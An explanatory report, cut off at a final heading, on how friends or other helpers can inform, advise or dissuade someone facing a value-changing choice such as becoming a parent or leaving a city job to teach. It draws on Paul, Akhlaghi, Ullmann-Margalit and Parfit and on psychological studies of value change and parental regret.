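# Helping someone through a transformative choice that will change their values

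## What a transformative choice is and what it asks of a helper

A transformative choice is a choice about whether to have an experience that gives someone knowledge they could not get otherwise and changes what they most care about. The usual example is becoming a parent. Philosophers also discuss emigrating, going to war, converting to a religion and changing careers. Since the philosopher L. A. Paul published *Transformative Experience* in 2014, most writers on the subject have asked whether a person can make such a choice rationally. Fewer have asked about those who may inform, advise or assist the person choosing, or try to dissuade them. In this report, a helper is anyone in that position, human or AI.

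The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi (2022) describes two cases in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*. In the first, Siavash has a high-paying job in the city and has lately been thinking of leaving it to become a school teacher. His best friend, Shireen, wonders whether to try to stop him. Suppose she knows that he has expensive tastes, which a teacher's salary probably won't cover, and that he would see less of his current colleagues. In the second case, Adam is thinking about becoming a parent, and his brother Charlie wonders whether to try to stop him. Neither Shireen nor Charlie has anything to gain. A third character, Jack, does have a selfish motive, because he wants to keep his childhood sweetheart from taking up a scholarship at a distant university.

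The ordinary rule for helping adults is to go by their values rather than one's own. If Siavash were choosing a holiday, Shireen would think about what he likes. For his career, the rule leads to two answers. Siavash today enjoys what his salary buys, which counts against the move. After five years in a classroom, he may care a great deal about his pupils and hardly at all about restaurants, and staying put would then seem the mistake. Both sets of values are his, and Akhlaghi thinks it arbitrary to favor the interests of the present Siavash over those of the future one, or the reverse. The gap between present and future values may be wider still for Adam, because the person he would come to value most does not exist yet.

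### Two kinds of transformation

*Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) restates Paul's definition, under which a transformative experience in the strict sense is both epistemically and personally transformative. An experience is epistemically transformative for someone if it is of a kind new to them and they have to go through it to know what it is like. Afterwards they can also accurately imagine other situations that involve it, which they could not do before. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a core preference, and with it something important about what the person cares about or what kind of person they take themselves to be.

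Either can happen without the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats Paul's example of tasting durian, a fruit, for the first time. People who have eaten it can tell a newcomer that it smells like dead rats and that everyone either loves or despises it, but the newcomer still doesn't know how it tastes or whether they will love it. They learn both from one bite, and their priorities stay the same.

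Values can also change without such a discovery, as in a story of Derek Parfit's that Chang retells in *Transformative Choices* (2015). A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, wants his older and richer self to give his wealth to the peasants. The older man has become conservative and would rather keep most of it. His priorities changed over the years, and nothing in the story requires an experience that he could not have imagined at twenty. Marcus Arvan, in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), reports the philosopher Briggs's general point that preferences can shift without any transformative experience.

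Becoming a parent can do both at once, and Paul thinks the two changes are connected. Once someone knows what it is like to be attached to a child, they learn more about themselves and what matters to them, and their values change as a result. Paul (2022), in *At the Still Point of the Turning World*, traces the same sequence in Karl Marlantes, an American Marine in Vietnam. Recruits can learn from veterans that battle will be terrible, but not how. Marlantes learned this by fighting, and came home with different views of honor, sacrifice and his own character.

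New knowledge may not be the only thing that changes a person's values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* allows that the personal change may merely arise alongside the epistemic one. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in a post for Cardiff University, cites work by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift to fit the society they have joined. Their surroundings seem to cause much of that change. The cause matters to a helper because Siavash's later values would have some claim to be better informed if he came to love teaching by learning something about it, but not if he merely picked up his colleagues' outlook.

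Whether an experience is transformative also depends on who has it. Pereira points out in *Transformative Experiences* that none of the usual examples is certain to transform everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul conceded to a critic, Elizabeth Harman, that someone with enough similar experience might already know what parenthood is like, in which case the transformation happened earlier. So a helper can't tell from the type of choice alone whether it will be transformative. If Siavash had taught evening classes for ten years, little about the classroom would surprise him, and his choice would be hard in a more ordinary way. Akhlaghi treats Siavash's choice as transformative, which is plausible given the facts he describes, but Adam's choice is a clearer case.

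Chang doubts that epistemic transformation is common. A childless person has belonged to a family and looked after others, and can question parents who resemble them, so they know something of what having a child would be like. She adds that people deciding whether to have a child are mostly deciding whether to bring someone into the world, and only secondarily whether to have a certain experience. If she is right, Charlie can know more about his choice in advance than Paul would allow. He still faces two sets of values, and Chang grants that the childless self need not be more "you" than the parent, and that both may have perfectly rational preferences.

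### Ullmann-Margalit's big decisions

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had described much of this thirty years before Paul's book. She compared decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to Newton's laws, which hold for middle-sized objects but fail for the very small and the very large. She thought that decision theory likewise covers only middle-sized decisions. *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021) illustrates the three sizes with grocery shopping. Taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes off the shelf is a small decision, because there is nothing to deliberate about and the shopper just picks. Planning the week's shopping is a medium decision, in which the shopper weighs stable preferences against prices and a budget. A decision is big when it would change the preferences the shopping list is based on.

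In 1984/85 Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, gave big decisions of this kind four marks:

1. They change the person's core, meaning their beliefs and desires, and do so fairly abruptly. Every choice changes people a little; she had in mind a sharp break.
2. They are irrevocable. Going back is either impossible or prohibitively costly.
3. The person makes them in awareness, believing that there are at least two live options and that the decision is core-changing and irrevocable.
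4. The rejected option casts a shadow. The person goes on measuring the life they have against the one they turned down.

One of her tentative examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved. Adam's choice fits all four marks if he understands what kind of choice it is. Siavash's fits the second less well, since he could probably find another job in the city. But Ullmann-Margalit argued that if the choice has changed a person's core, they go back as a different person. Paul makes a similar point about decisions that look reversible but involve an experience that can't be erased.

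Awareness is the mark most directly useful to helpers, and a person can lack part of it in two ways. Someone who feels that there is no alternative is doing what Ullmann-Margalit calls converting, and typically comes to see their old life as wrong. Someone who makes a series of decisions without noticing that they add up to a big one is drifting. An informed onlooker may notice this before the person does, and Ullmann-Margalit thought that people who drift are sometimes deceiving themselves. Paul's definition doesn't require awareness, so a choice can be transformative even if nobody involved has noticed. In that case, the most useful thing a friend can do may be to mention it.

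Ullmann-Margalit also suggested cutting the big step into small reversible ones. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic with an offer from a foreign university can go for a term first. Siavash could try helping in a school during his holidays. Ullmann-Margalit admitted that the strategy won't always be available. Adam, for example, can look after other people's children, but he can't try out having his own. The strategy also has a hazard, because a series of small steps looks just like drifting from the outside, and the person needs to keep in view where the steps lead.

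### What counts as a change of values

The difficulty of two sets arises only where values change, and plenty of other changes look similar.

Valuing something is more than wanting it. A smoker may badly want a cigarette while wishing the craving would go away. Someone who values music still cares about it on days when they don't feel like playing, takes it into account when they plan, minds when it goes badly, and stands by all of this on reflection. In Paul's description, Marlantes changed after the war both in what he cared about and in what he thought was important to care about.

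A change of taste is shallower. In a post for Oxford University Press, Pettigrew imagines being offered a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when he turns 80. He loves the place now but expects to care little for it by then. He uses the case to show a conflict between his present and future values, using "values" broadly to cover anything a person would pay for. In the narrower sense, only a liking has faded. His idea of a good life could be the same at both ages, and a friend choosing his eightieth-birthday present would have no deep problem.

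Circumstances can change while values stay fixed. Ullmann-Margalit said that a new style or standard of living does not by itself change a person's core. If Siavash takes the teaching job and still measures success by income, he will be poorer but have the same values, and Shireen's worry about his tastes will turn out to be right by the values he held both before and after the choice.

A new belief about means doesn't give someone a new end either. Suppose Siavash has always wanted above all to be useful, and has stayed in the city so that he could give money away. When he learns that the schools nearby can't find teachers, he changes his plan, but his purpose is still to be useful. Ullmann-Margalit described how people generally respond to new evidence by revising particular beliefs and working out the consequences for their other beliefs, while the overall structure survives. A big decision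 changes what she called the rationality base, the beliefs and desires from which a person reasons. It alters how they come to give things weight in the first place, which she compared to suddenly seeing a different figure in the same drawing, though their rules of reasoning may stay the same. Shireen can correct a mistaken belief about means by supplying facts, but when a decision would change someone's rationality base, she can't tell from facts alone which base to serve.

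Of the cases that resemble a transformative choice, a lapse of will is the one that does the most harm when a helper confuses the two. Before he hears the Sirens, Ulysses values his own life and his crew's above their song, but once he hears it he would steer for the rocks. Chang, who takes the case from Jon Elster, treats the later preference as irrational, so tying Ulysses to the mast serves him. Similarly, if Siavash becomes a teacher and wants to resign after one dreadful week, a friend may reasonably remind him why he started. But if Charlie thought Adam needed saving from his future devotion to a child, as Ulysses did from the Sirens' song, he would be treating a reasonable change of values as irrational.

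People disown a lapse and stand by their values, so a person's own approval can help tell the two apart, but only up to a point, because approval can change along with preferences. Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to turn into the "boring type" that his friends had become. He had a child, became boring as he had predicted, and was happy. Beforehand he disapproved of the preferences he would acquire, but afterwards he approved of having them. Ullmann-Margalit answered the question of whether he was right to have the child by asking who is asking, who is answering, and on whose behalf.

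### From informing to preventing

Shireen and Charlie can do a lot to help without stopping anyone. The table lists the kinds of help from least to most intrusive.

| Kind of help | Shireen with Siavash | Charlie with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Tells him what teachers earn | Describes his own first months as a father, if he has children |
| Ask questions | Asks what he would miss about the office | Asks what he hopes for from having a child |
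| Advise | Says what she would do in his place, and why | Says whether he thinks the time is right |
| Give practical support | Finds a school that will let him sit in for a week | Offers to look after the baby on Fridays |
| Dissuade | Sets out to talk him out of it | Sets out to talk him out of it |
| Prevent | Hides the letter offering him a training place | Threatens to break with him unless he drops the idea |

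Practical support comes after advice because it changes the options themselves, making one of them easier to take. The order is only rough. A friend who passes on only the discouraging facts is already dissuading, whatever they call it. Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion, manipulation, coercion and force all as interference, and these fall in the last two rows. Manipulation is hard to place, but it is closer to hiding the letter than to arguing because it bypasses the person's judgment, even though it may look like talk.

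How much justification a helper needs depends on the choice as well as the kind of help. Akhlaghi observes that keeping a friend from their first cheeseburger would need far less justification than keeping them from university, which is much more likely to change their core values. He also allows that it can matter whether the friend asked for the interference.

Later gratitude is weaker evidence of good help than it seems. Pettigrew notes that someone may judge a nudge, a mild way of steering their decision, legitimate afterwards only because it changed their values. If Shireen talks Siavash into staying in the city, and ten more years there make him glad he stayed, he will be judging her help by values that it helped to give him.

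### Three separate questions

Paul argues that choices like Siavash's and Adam's escape the usual rational assessment because the chooser can't know beforehand what kind of person he would become, and a helper is not obviously better placed to know. Charlie may remember the joy of holding his own newborn, but Akhlaghi points out that Adam, with a different history, might feel fear and resentment.

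Even a perfect forecast of both lives would not settle which set of Adam's values Charlie should serve. The forecast might show that Adam will be glad to be a father if he has a child and glad to be childless if he doesn't. *Transformative Experience* (Villiger, 2024) lists past, present and transformed preferences as candidates for the values that count. Value-fulfillment theory is one attempt at an answer. It holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person succeeds over time by the standards of their own suitable values.

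Even if Charlie knew which life would be better for Adam, that knowledge alone wouldn't entitle him to steer Adam into it. Paul says that experts and friends can't, or shouldn't, make the decision for a prospective parent, who will be responsible for it and raise the child. Akhlaghi goes further and proposes that people have a moral right to find out for themselves who they will become. He designed this right so that it doesn't depend on what anyone can know about the person Siavash will become, or on whether Siavash's present or later interests come first.

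## What a helper can know about how someone will change

In decision theory, the rational choice is the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose Siavash gives teaching a 60 percent chance of suiting him, which he rates at 10, and a 40 percent chance of wearing him out, which he rates at -5. The expected value of teaching is 4, so he should leave a city job that he rates at 3. L. A. Paul argues, in essence, that he has no honest way of arriving at the 10 or the -5. If she is right, Shireen can't supply those numbers either, and much of the advice friends give each other is guesswork.

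### Paul's argument

Paul first made the argument about parenthood, so Adam's case shows it best:

1. To choose rationally, Adam must be able to set a value on each outcome that his options might lead to.
2. The value of becoming a parent depends above all on what it would be like for him to live that life. Paul calls this its subjective value.
3. He can't know what being a parent is like until he is one.
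4. So he can't set a value on becoming a parent, and he can't rationally choose it or reject it in the usual way.

Paul supports the claim about knowledge with the philosopher Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. In Paul's account, quoted in *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015), Mary doesn't know whether seeing red will fill her with joy or with fear. Even if somebody could assure her that it will be joy, she wouldn't know what joy at seeing red is like. Villiger explains that Paul also assumes that people find the subjective value of an outcome by imagining themselves in it, and that they can do this only for kinds of experience they have already had.

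Reuter and Messerli (2018) note in *Transformative Decisions* that a choice that can't be rational in this sense isn't therefore irrational, because the theory can't assess it. Charlie would be misusing Paul's argument if he told Adam that it was irrational to want a child.

The argument also covers more choices than Paul may have wanted. Dougherty and colleagues point out that it would apply to a first taste of Szechuan peppercorns and a first kiss. It would even apply to accepting a date, because a date has a small chance of leading to parenthood and the calculation requires a value for every possible outcome. Paul later limited the argument to high-stakes choices in which other people's reports conflict and the person's core preferences also change.

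### Whether the chooser needs the missing value

Some critics reject the demand that Adam find a value for each outcome by looking inward. Isaacs and Khan, as Villiger describes their view, object that standard decision theory starts from the preferences a person has now, however they came by them. On this view, becoming a parent is just a choice made under great uncertainty. Economists commonly go further and treat a choice as rational so long as the person's preferences are consistent. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C mustn't prefer C to A.

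This makes Adam's choice rational, but it gives Charlie no basis for helping him choose, because a consistent preference passes the test whether it is for having a child or for staying childless. Adam has neither preference yet and wants help forming one. Paul's argument is about this stage, before a preference has formed.

Other critics doubt that what a life feels like matters so much. Villiger counts Bykvist and Stefánsson (*Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, 2017) among the philosophers who think other values are often enough to settle the choice, at least for people who care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. Adam may think raising a child well is worthwhile, whatever the experience is like. Paul accepts that her argument doesn't apply to someone who wants a child only to have an heir, but she thinks most prospective parents in rich Western countries aren't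 like that.

Reuter and Messerli use a model in which each consideration has a weight and the weights add up to 1. Suppose Adam is deciding whether to have a child. He gives a weight of 0.40 to what his partner wants, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what fatherhood would be like, which he can't know. If his partner very much wants a child and the money favors neither side, having a child scores 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175, before counting what fatherhood would be like. Even if fatherhood would feel dreadful, that adds at most 0.25 to not having a child, so having one still wins by 0.575 to 0.425 and Adam can decide without knowing. If his partner wants a child but the money counts against it, the scores are 0.40 and 0.35, and the result depends on what fatherhood would be like. Once the unknown experience has a weight of half or more, it can always change the result.

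Reuter and Messerli asked 53 people without children to imagine deciding whether to have one, and to rate from 0 to 10 how much weight they would give each of six considerations. What parenthood would feel like received 17 percent of the total weight on average, behind the partner's wishes at 20 percent and costs at 19. They didn't ask whether each consideration counted for or against having a child. Instead, they went through all 32 possible combinations for the other five, and calculated that the unknown feeling of parenthood would determine the decision in about 35 percent of cases. They concluded that people have roughly a 65 percent chance of choosing rationally.

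That percentage depends on treating all 32 combinations as equally likely, and the participants were only imagining the choice. A more serious weakness is that the model never lets the unknown experience count for more than the weight assigned to it in advance. Paul worries that parenthood might be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else, and Villiger defends her on this point. People who have never been parents can't rule that out by giving the experience a low rating, since they don't know what they are rating. Still, the survey is a useful corrective for helpers, because Charlie can help Adam find out about much of what people say they care about in this choice, such as money, a partner's wishes and other plans.

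### Estimating a value without the experience

Paul's argument is weakest where it moves from not knowing what an experience is like to not knowing how good it is. Dougherty and colleagues separate the two. Most people don't know what torture or a year in solitary confinement is like, but they know either would be terrible. They can know this because having an experience is only one way of learning its value.

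People can also learn from what others report. Dougherty and colleagues imagine a fairground closet in which visitors have an extremely rare experience. Entry is free, and the thousands who have gone in all valued the experience greatly, so a newcomer has excellent reason to go in despite having no idea what happens inside. Reports are usually more mixed. If half of those who try durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, a newcomer should think the two reactions equally likely, and whether to take a bite depends on how they feel about risk.

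Behavior is also evidence of whether an experience is enjoyable. Anyone watching a dog race along a beach can see that it is enjoying itself, though no human knows what being a dog is like. New experiences also usually resemble old ones, so someone who hates anchovies and soy sauce can guess that they will hate Vegemite, an intensely salty spread. Similarly, a childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children, and doesn't much mind the unpleasant parts, has some grounds for expecting to value parenthood. Paul replies that other people's children are not similar enough to one's own. Dougherty and colleagues agree that the teacher won't fully know what being a parent is like, but think partial knowledge is enough for an estimate.

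They also think the story of Mary conflates two kinds of ignorance: not knowing what a particular experience is like, and not knowing which of several experiences one will have. Someone who leaves work without knowing whether they will walk home wet or dry has the second kind. Mary's predicament seems serious mainly because she can't tell whether red will delight or frighten her, and expected value was designed to handle that kind of uncertainty.

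A practical difficulty remains, because the evidence may be too thin or too contradictory to support any estimate. The two sides disagree less about this than they seem to. Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul accepts the use of testimony in the closet and durian cases, and thinks the special problem arises with experiences that people value very differently. Whether a helper can make an estimate therefore depends largely on how much people's responses vary and whether anyone can predict a particular person's response, both of which psychologists can at least try to measure.

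### Other people's evidence and one's own decision

Paul also objects that relying on statistics and testimony can alienate people from their own decisions. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides not to have one because the data show she would be better off without one. She also imagines Anne, who has always expected a child to make her miserable but has one because the data suggest otherwise. Paul finds both decisions bizarre because each woman ignores her own sense of what her life would be like.

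Dougherty and colleagues see nothing odd here. Anne has learned something about how well her own preferences are likely to be satisfied, and has changed her mind. Her decision is first-personal in that it aims at what she wants, and it doesn't also have to be based on what she imagines.

Paul's later *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019) grants that expert advice can supply the missing knowledge about value. An expert could tell a blind man that green will be his favorite color if he gains his sight. He still wouldn't know what seeing green is like, and Paul thinks this matters because such changes have downsides. He will probably find it harder to get around than before, and his relationships with his wife and children will change. Knowing what he is getting in return would help him understand why he is willing to accept those downsides.

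Her stronger example is the frontal lobotomy. Even if everybody who has had one seems contented afterwards, that is no reason to have one, because the operation produces the contentment. Similarly, happy parents are evidence of how Adam would feel once parenthood had changed him, but he may not yet see why that should count for him now.

Dougherty and colleagues seem right that Adam can take in a statistic and make it part of his own thinking, as he would with a medical risk. The lobotomy example bears on a separate question, how much weight his later approval deserves. So Charlie can tell Adam what he knows about how parents feel, as long as he doesn't present it as the answer. Paul suggests that Adam ask whether he wants to discover what life as a parent is like.

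### Asking someone who has been through it

If Charlie is a father, he can offer experience that a childless brother can't. Paul doubts that films and novels can get anyone over what she calls the "epistemic wall" between observing an experience and having it. She recommends believing people who have had the experience more than one's own imagination would suggest.

But Charlie knows only what fatherhood has been like for him. Adam might experience it differently because of his history, as Akhlaghi warns and as the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued about such events in general. If Adam is the elder and spent his teens looking after Charlie, a baby may feel to him like the return of an old duty, even though fatherhood was an adventure for Charlie.

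Memory also makes people's accounts of a change less reliable. Tran (2024), who studies what people expect from having children, notes that those beliefs can change once the children arrive, and that only measurements taken beforehand can show what role they played. When Charlie says that fatherhood has been everything he hoped for, he may be describing hopes he acquired later. He is also only one parent, and parents who dislike parenthood may be slower to say so to a brother who is considering it. Shireen's task is easier because she can introduce Siavash to several people who left well-paid jobs to teach, including one who went back.

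### How much values change after major events

Most psychologists who study values use a model by Shalom Schwartz, which arranges ten broad values in a circle. Neighboring values share a motive, and opposite ones conflict. Concern for other people lies opposite status and success, while tradition and security lie opposite openness to change.

*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies with samples of 36 to almost 55,000 people. Nearly all the studies measured values before and after an event, though a few compared different cohorts. The overall change was small, at 0.33 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another). But results varied so much between studies that Pop and David don't think a single overall figure means much. The table gives some of their averages for particular events, in standard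 deviations.

| What happened | Concern for others | Tradition and security | Status and success | Openness to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Emigration | not reported | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Economic change in the region | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Only the passing of time | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

In the bottom row, people's values shifted about as much when nothing in particular happened as they did during a course of education, and more than they did after emigration. Some of the change that follows an event would presumably have happened anyway, so a helper should be cautious about attributing all of it to the event. The 0.79 for economic change comes from only two samples.

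The direction of change is also unclear. In Schwartz's model, people who come to care more about tradition should care less about openness, but every figure in the table is positive. Pop and David looked for any change without predicting its direction, so it is safer to read the figures as showing only how much values changed. The birth of a child was among the events they looked for, but they give no separate result for it.

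Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, measured the same people's values twice, three months to two years apart, in four groups: 811 high school students in and around Germany, two groups of British university students (129 and 119), and 135 Australian adults aged 18 to 67. In all four groups, values with a shared motive tended to rise or fall together, while conflicting ones tended to move in opposite directions. So if Siavash comes to care more about other people's welfare, he will probably care somewhat less about status.

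The Australians also reported what had happened to them in the meantime. Those who had been through more upheaval changed more, but the correlation was only 0.25, so upheaval accounted for about 6 percent of the differences in how much people changed. The amount of upheaval predicted change in only one value, tradition, which became more important to some people and less important to others.

Research on events that people don't choose points to the same kind of linked change. *Individuals' values over the lifecycle* (Petit, 2021) used two British cohort studies to examine people who had been through cancer and parents whose first child was a girl rather than a boy. Both events were associated with a rise in conservative values, in Schwartz's sense of tradition and security. Concern for others then fell by about a third as much as conservative values had risen. Petit interprets the fall as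 a result of that rise, which requires assuming that neither event affects concern for others directly. This assumption is doubtful for cancer.

### What happens to parents

Some researchers find surprisingly little change in people's goals when they become parents, even though parenthood is the standard example of a choice that changes people's values. In *Stability and change in major life goals during the transition to parenthood*, Wehner, van Scheppingen and Bleidorn compared 248 parents with 294 people who had a partner but no children, at two points in time. On average, the importance people placed on achievement, power, variety, belonging, helping others and intimacy barely changed when they became parents.

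They did find that women without children cared more about achievement and variety than mothers did, and they attribute this to which women become mothers. *The motivational foundations of childbearing* (Tartakovsky and Mizrahi, 2025) reports similar differences among 1,122 childless adults in Israel aged 18 to 35. Those who felt positively about having children already put more weight on tradition and on caring for people close to them, and less on independence. If Charlie compares his friends who have children with his friends who don't, he may mistake a difference that existed before any of them had children for an effect of parenthood.

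But selection is only part of the explanation. In a German dissertation, Buchinger found that women's career and family goals helped predict which of them became mothers. Buchinger also found that parenthood then widened the existing gap between men and women, with fathers caring more about career success and less about family than mothers did.

Small average changes could be consistent with the upheaval that Paul describes for two reasons. First, questionnaires ask about goals in general. Adam might rate intimacy as highly as before but organize his whole life around one particular child. Second, an average can hide changes in opposite directions. *An exploratory analysis of changes in work values among nurses* (2026) compares how 199 nurses valued different aspects of work before their first pregnancy and at the time of the survey. The average change for the external rewards of work was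 close to zero, but these rewards became more important to 58 nurses and less important to 74, and stayed the same for only 67. Some of these differences will be error, especially since the nurses seem to have rated their earlier values from memory.

Adam may want to know whether he would wish he had chosen differently, and surveys of regret come closer to answering that. *How many parents regret having children* (Piotrowski, 2021) reviews two earlier surveys. In 2013, 7 percent of American parents over 45 said that they would have no children if they could start again. In Germany in 2016, 8 percent of parents fully agreed that they would not want children if they could choose again, and another 11 percent rather agreed, so the German figure is 8 or 19 percent depending on whether the second group counts as regretful. Piotrowski then put a yes-or-no question to 1,175 Polish parents aged 18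 to 40, ran a second survey of 1,280 people, and found regret more common than in either the United States or Germany.

These rates describe how parents judge the choice by the values they have now, which parenthood may have shaped. To compare the two options, Adam would also need to know how many people regret staying childless, which a survey of parents can't measure.

### Whether people can predict their own change

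*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) gives Adam some reason to doubt his own sense of how much he will change, though he might reasonably trust it over any survey. More than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 reported either how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years or how much they expected them to change in the next ten. At every age, people believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little from then on.

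Psychologists have concluded that people underestimate how much they will change. A common criticism is that the evidence relies on memory, and people may exaggerate how different they used to be. To rule that out for values, researchers would have to record people's predictions and measure the same people again ten years later. The finding is also about change in general, so it doesn't show that people are especially bad at foreseeing the effects of a particular choice.

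In a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), cited by Villiger, people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This is some evidence against Paul's claim that imagination fails in a special way in these cases, though it concerns feelings and not values, and people may be mediocre at predicting both kinds of outcome. Charlie has no reason to dismiss Adam's expectations about fatherhood. He could ask Adam how much his priorities have changed since he was 20, and whether he expected them to.

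### What a helper can report

To predict how someone's values will change, a helper has to start with that particular person. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023) describes a study in which Bardi and colleagues measured the values of police trainees in England before training and nine months later. Trainees who already considered certain values important were more likely to develop them further. If the same is true of teachers, Shireen's best clue is what attracts Siavash to the job. If it is the pupils, she can tell him that he will probably come to care more about them, and perhaps less about his salary. If he mainly wants to get away from his boss, she can predict much less.

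She should also tell him that many people change little, some change a good deal, and they don't all change in the same direction. That would be more accurate than saying "Teachers come to care less about money." Even if that were true on average, Siavash might be one of those who come to care more about money once they have less.

Paul objects to relying on group figures at all, because data about large groups don't show how one person will respond. That is true, but the figures can still provide a starting point. If Charlie knew only that Adam was an American considering parenthood, 7 percent would be a sensible first estimate of Adam's chance of regretting it. Charlie knows much more than that, but it is hard to tell how he should adjust the estimate. Piotrowski links regret to money trouble, marital status, hardship in the parent's own childhood and having a child with special needs.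 Adam may belong to only some of these groups, and the published rates don't cover his exact combination. They also don't show that money trouble causes the regret, so Charlie can't promise that a better-paid job would protect Adam from it.

The surveys also cover only people who became parents, most of whom presumably wanted to. Piotrowski cites the sociologist Orna Donath's suggestion that social pressure is an important cause of regret, because it leads some women to have children without being convinced that it is right for them. If so, the general rate probably understates the risk of regret for someone who has a child mainly because others talked him into it. Charlie should find out how much Adam wants a child before quoting any figure.

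## Serving the present values or the later ones

If Charlie knew exactly how fatherhood would change Adam, he could follow one of two simple rules, serving either the values Adam has while choosing or the values Adam will have once he is living with the result. People often appeal to both. A friend who says "it's your decision" is deferring to present values, and one who says "you'll thank me one day" is counting on later ones.

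### The case for present values

One reason to serve present values is that only the present person has any authority. Suppose Siavash, who works in the city and has expensive tastes, asks Shireen to help him decide whether to become a teacher. The teacher he may become can't ask her for anything, consent to anything or resign from Siavash's current job. If she acts for that teacher, she has no instructions from him, and he will never exist if Siavash stays where he is.

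Another reason to serve the present values is integrity. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions. He expects that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If these were only tastes, he could plan for both, and might avoid signing petitions that could embarrass him in middle age. But he thinks a life devoted to status is contemptible. To give that ideal the same weight as his own, he would have to treat his own as a mere taste too. Parfit thinks this would be irrational and perhaps logically impossible. He compares it to belief. People can say they used to be wrong, or may be wrong one day, but they can't honestly say that something is true and that they don't believe it.

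Parfit answers the objection that people get wiser as they get older by arguing that if the young man really thought a particular future opinion was better justified, he would in effect hold it already. People's judgment can also get worse, and Parfit mentions poets who choose worse poems for each new edition of their selected works. He takes more seriously the worry that it is arrogant to trust one's ideals just because one holds them now. But anyone moved by that worry should give weight to the ideals of every well-informed person, not only those of their own future self.

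This argument is about how people should treat their own future ideals, but a helper is in a different position. Shireen may not share Siavash's present ideals or his later ones, so she wouldn't contradict herself by giving weight to both. For the argument to apply to her, it must also be good for people to live by their own convictions, even mistaken ones. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought so. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) explains that he saw independent worth in working out for oneself how to live and then living that way. If Shireen steered Siavash by convictions he doesn't have yet, he would lose some of that good, even if he ended up with a better life.

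Present values conflict with later ones less often than it may seem, because many of them are conditional. In an example of Parfit's, someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if they still feel like it then. Siavash probably wants to keep going to restaurants only if he still loves them. Ideals aren't conditional in this way. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) says that he wants to be honest and healthy in the future even if he has become dishonest and lazy by then. So Shireen could ask Siavash which of the things he values he would want to keep even if he stopped caring about them. She doesn't need to help him preserve the others if he becomes a teacher and no longer cares about them.

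### Parfit's Russian nobleman

Parfit's story of the Russian nobleman raises the question of how far a helper should go for someone's present values. The nobleman will inherit his estates in several years, and he knows that his socialist ideals may fade before then. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking for her consent is only his "corrupted later self". She promises. By middle age he has lost his ideals. He asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise.

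Parfit says most people think that someone of sound mind can release another person from any promise made to them. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order to the contrary, but then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. There are exceptions when something clouds a person's judgment. A friend who has promised never to give a smoker cigarettes can refuse when the smoker begs for one, and Ulysses's crew can leave him tied to the mast. But the nobleman has simply changed his mind, with nothing clouding his judgment.

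Parfit concludes that the wife can think she is still bound only if she believes that the man asking is, in some sense, not the man she promised. He finds this belief natural. She loves the young man she married and may feel that giving in would betray him. On Parfit's view of personal identity, the stages of a life are connected psychologically, and these connections can weaken over time. When they are weak enough, it makes sense to speak of an earlier and a later self. A promise to the earlier self is then like a promise to someone who has died and can no longer release anyone from it.

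The two reasons for serving present values now support opposite choices. When the wife has to act, only the middle-aged man can ask and decide, but she can be true to the young man's ideals only by refusing the middle-aged man's request.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts Parfit's view for the sake of argument and finds that it doesn't support the wife's refusal. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's land, because nobody can bind another person by a promise. The wife will have changed over twenty years too, so her earlier self's promise may not bind her either. Beck suggests that she is now the young man's widow, and so no longer the wife whose consent the document requires. Perhaps more plausibly, both of them have changed only in part. Then she keeps some of her obligation, and he keeps some of his right to release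 her, since she made the promise to her husband and not only to the socialist in him. Beck sees no way to tell whether the obligation or the right should prevail.

People may sympathize with the wife's refusal largely because they admire the nobleman's early ideals. Suppose instead that a young landowner makes his wife promise never to let him give anything away, but at fifty he is so shaken by the peasants' poverty that he wants to give to them. Few people would think she should hold him to his youthful greed, although he was just as sincere as the nobleman and the same number of years have passed. If admiration for the ideals explains the sympathy, the nobleman's case is weak evidence that helpers should serve earlier values because they are earlier. Shireen has even less reason than the wife to hold Siavash to what he values today, because he has never asked her to.

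### The person who lives with the result

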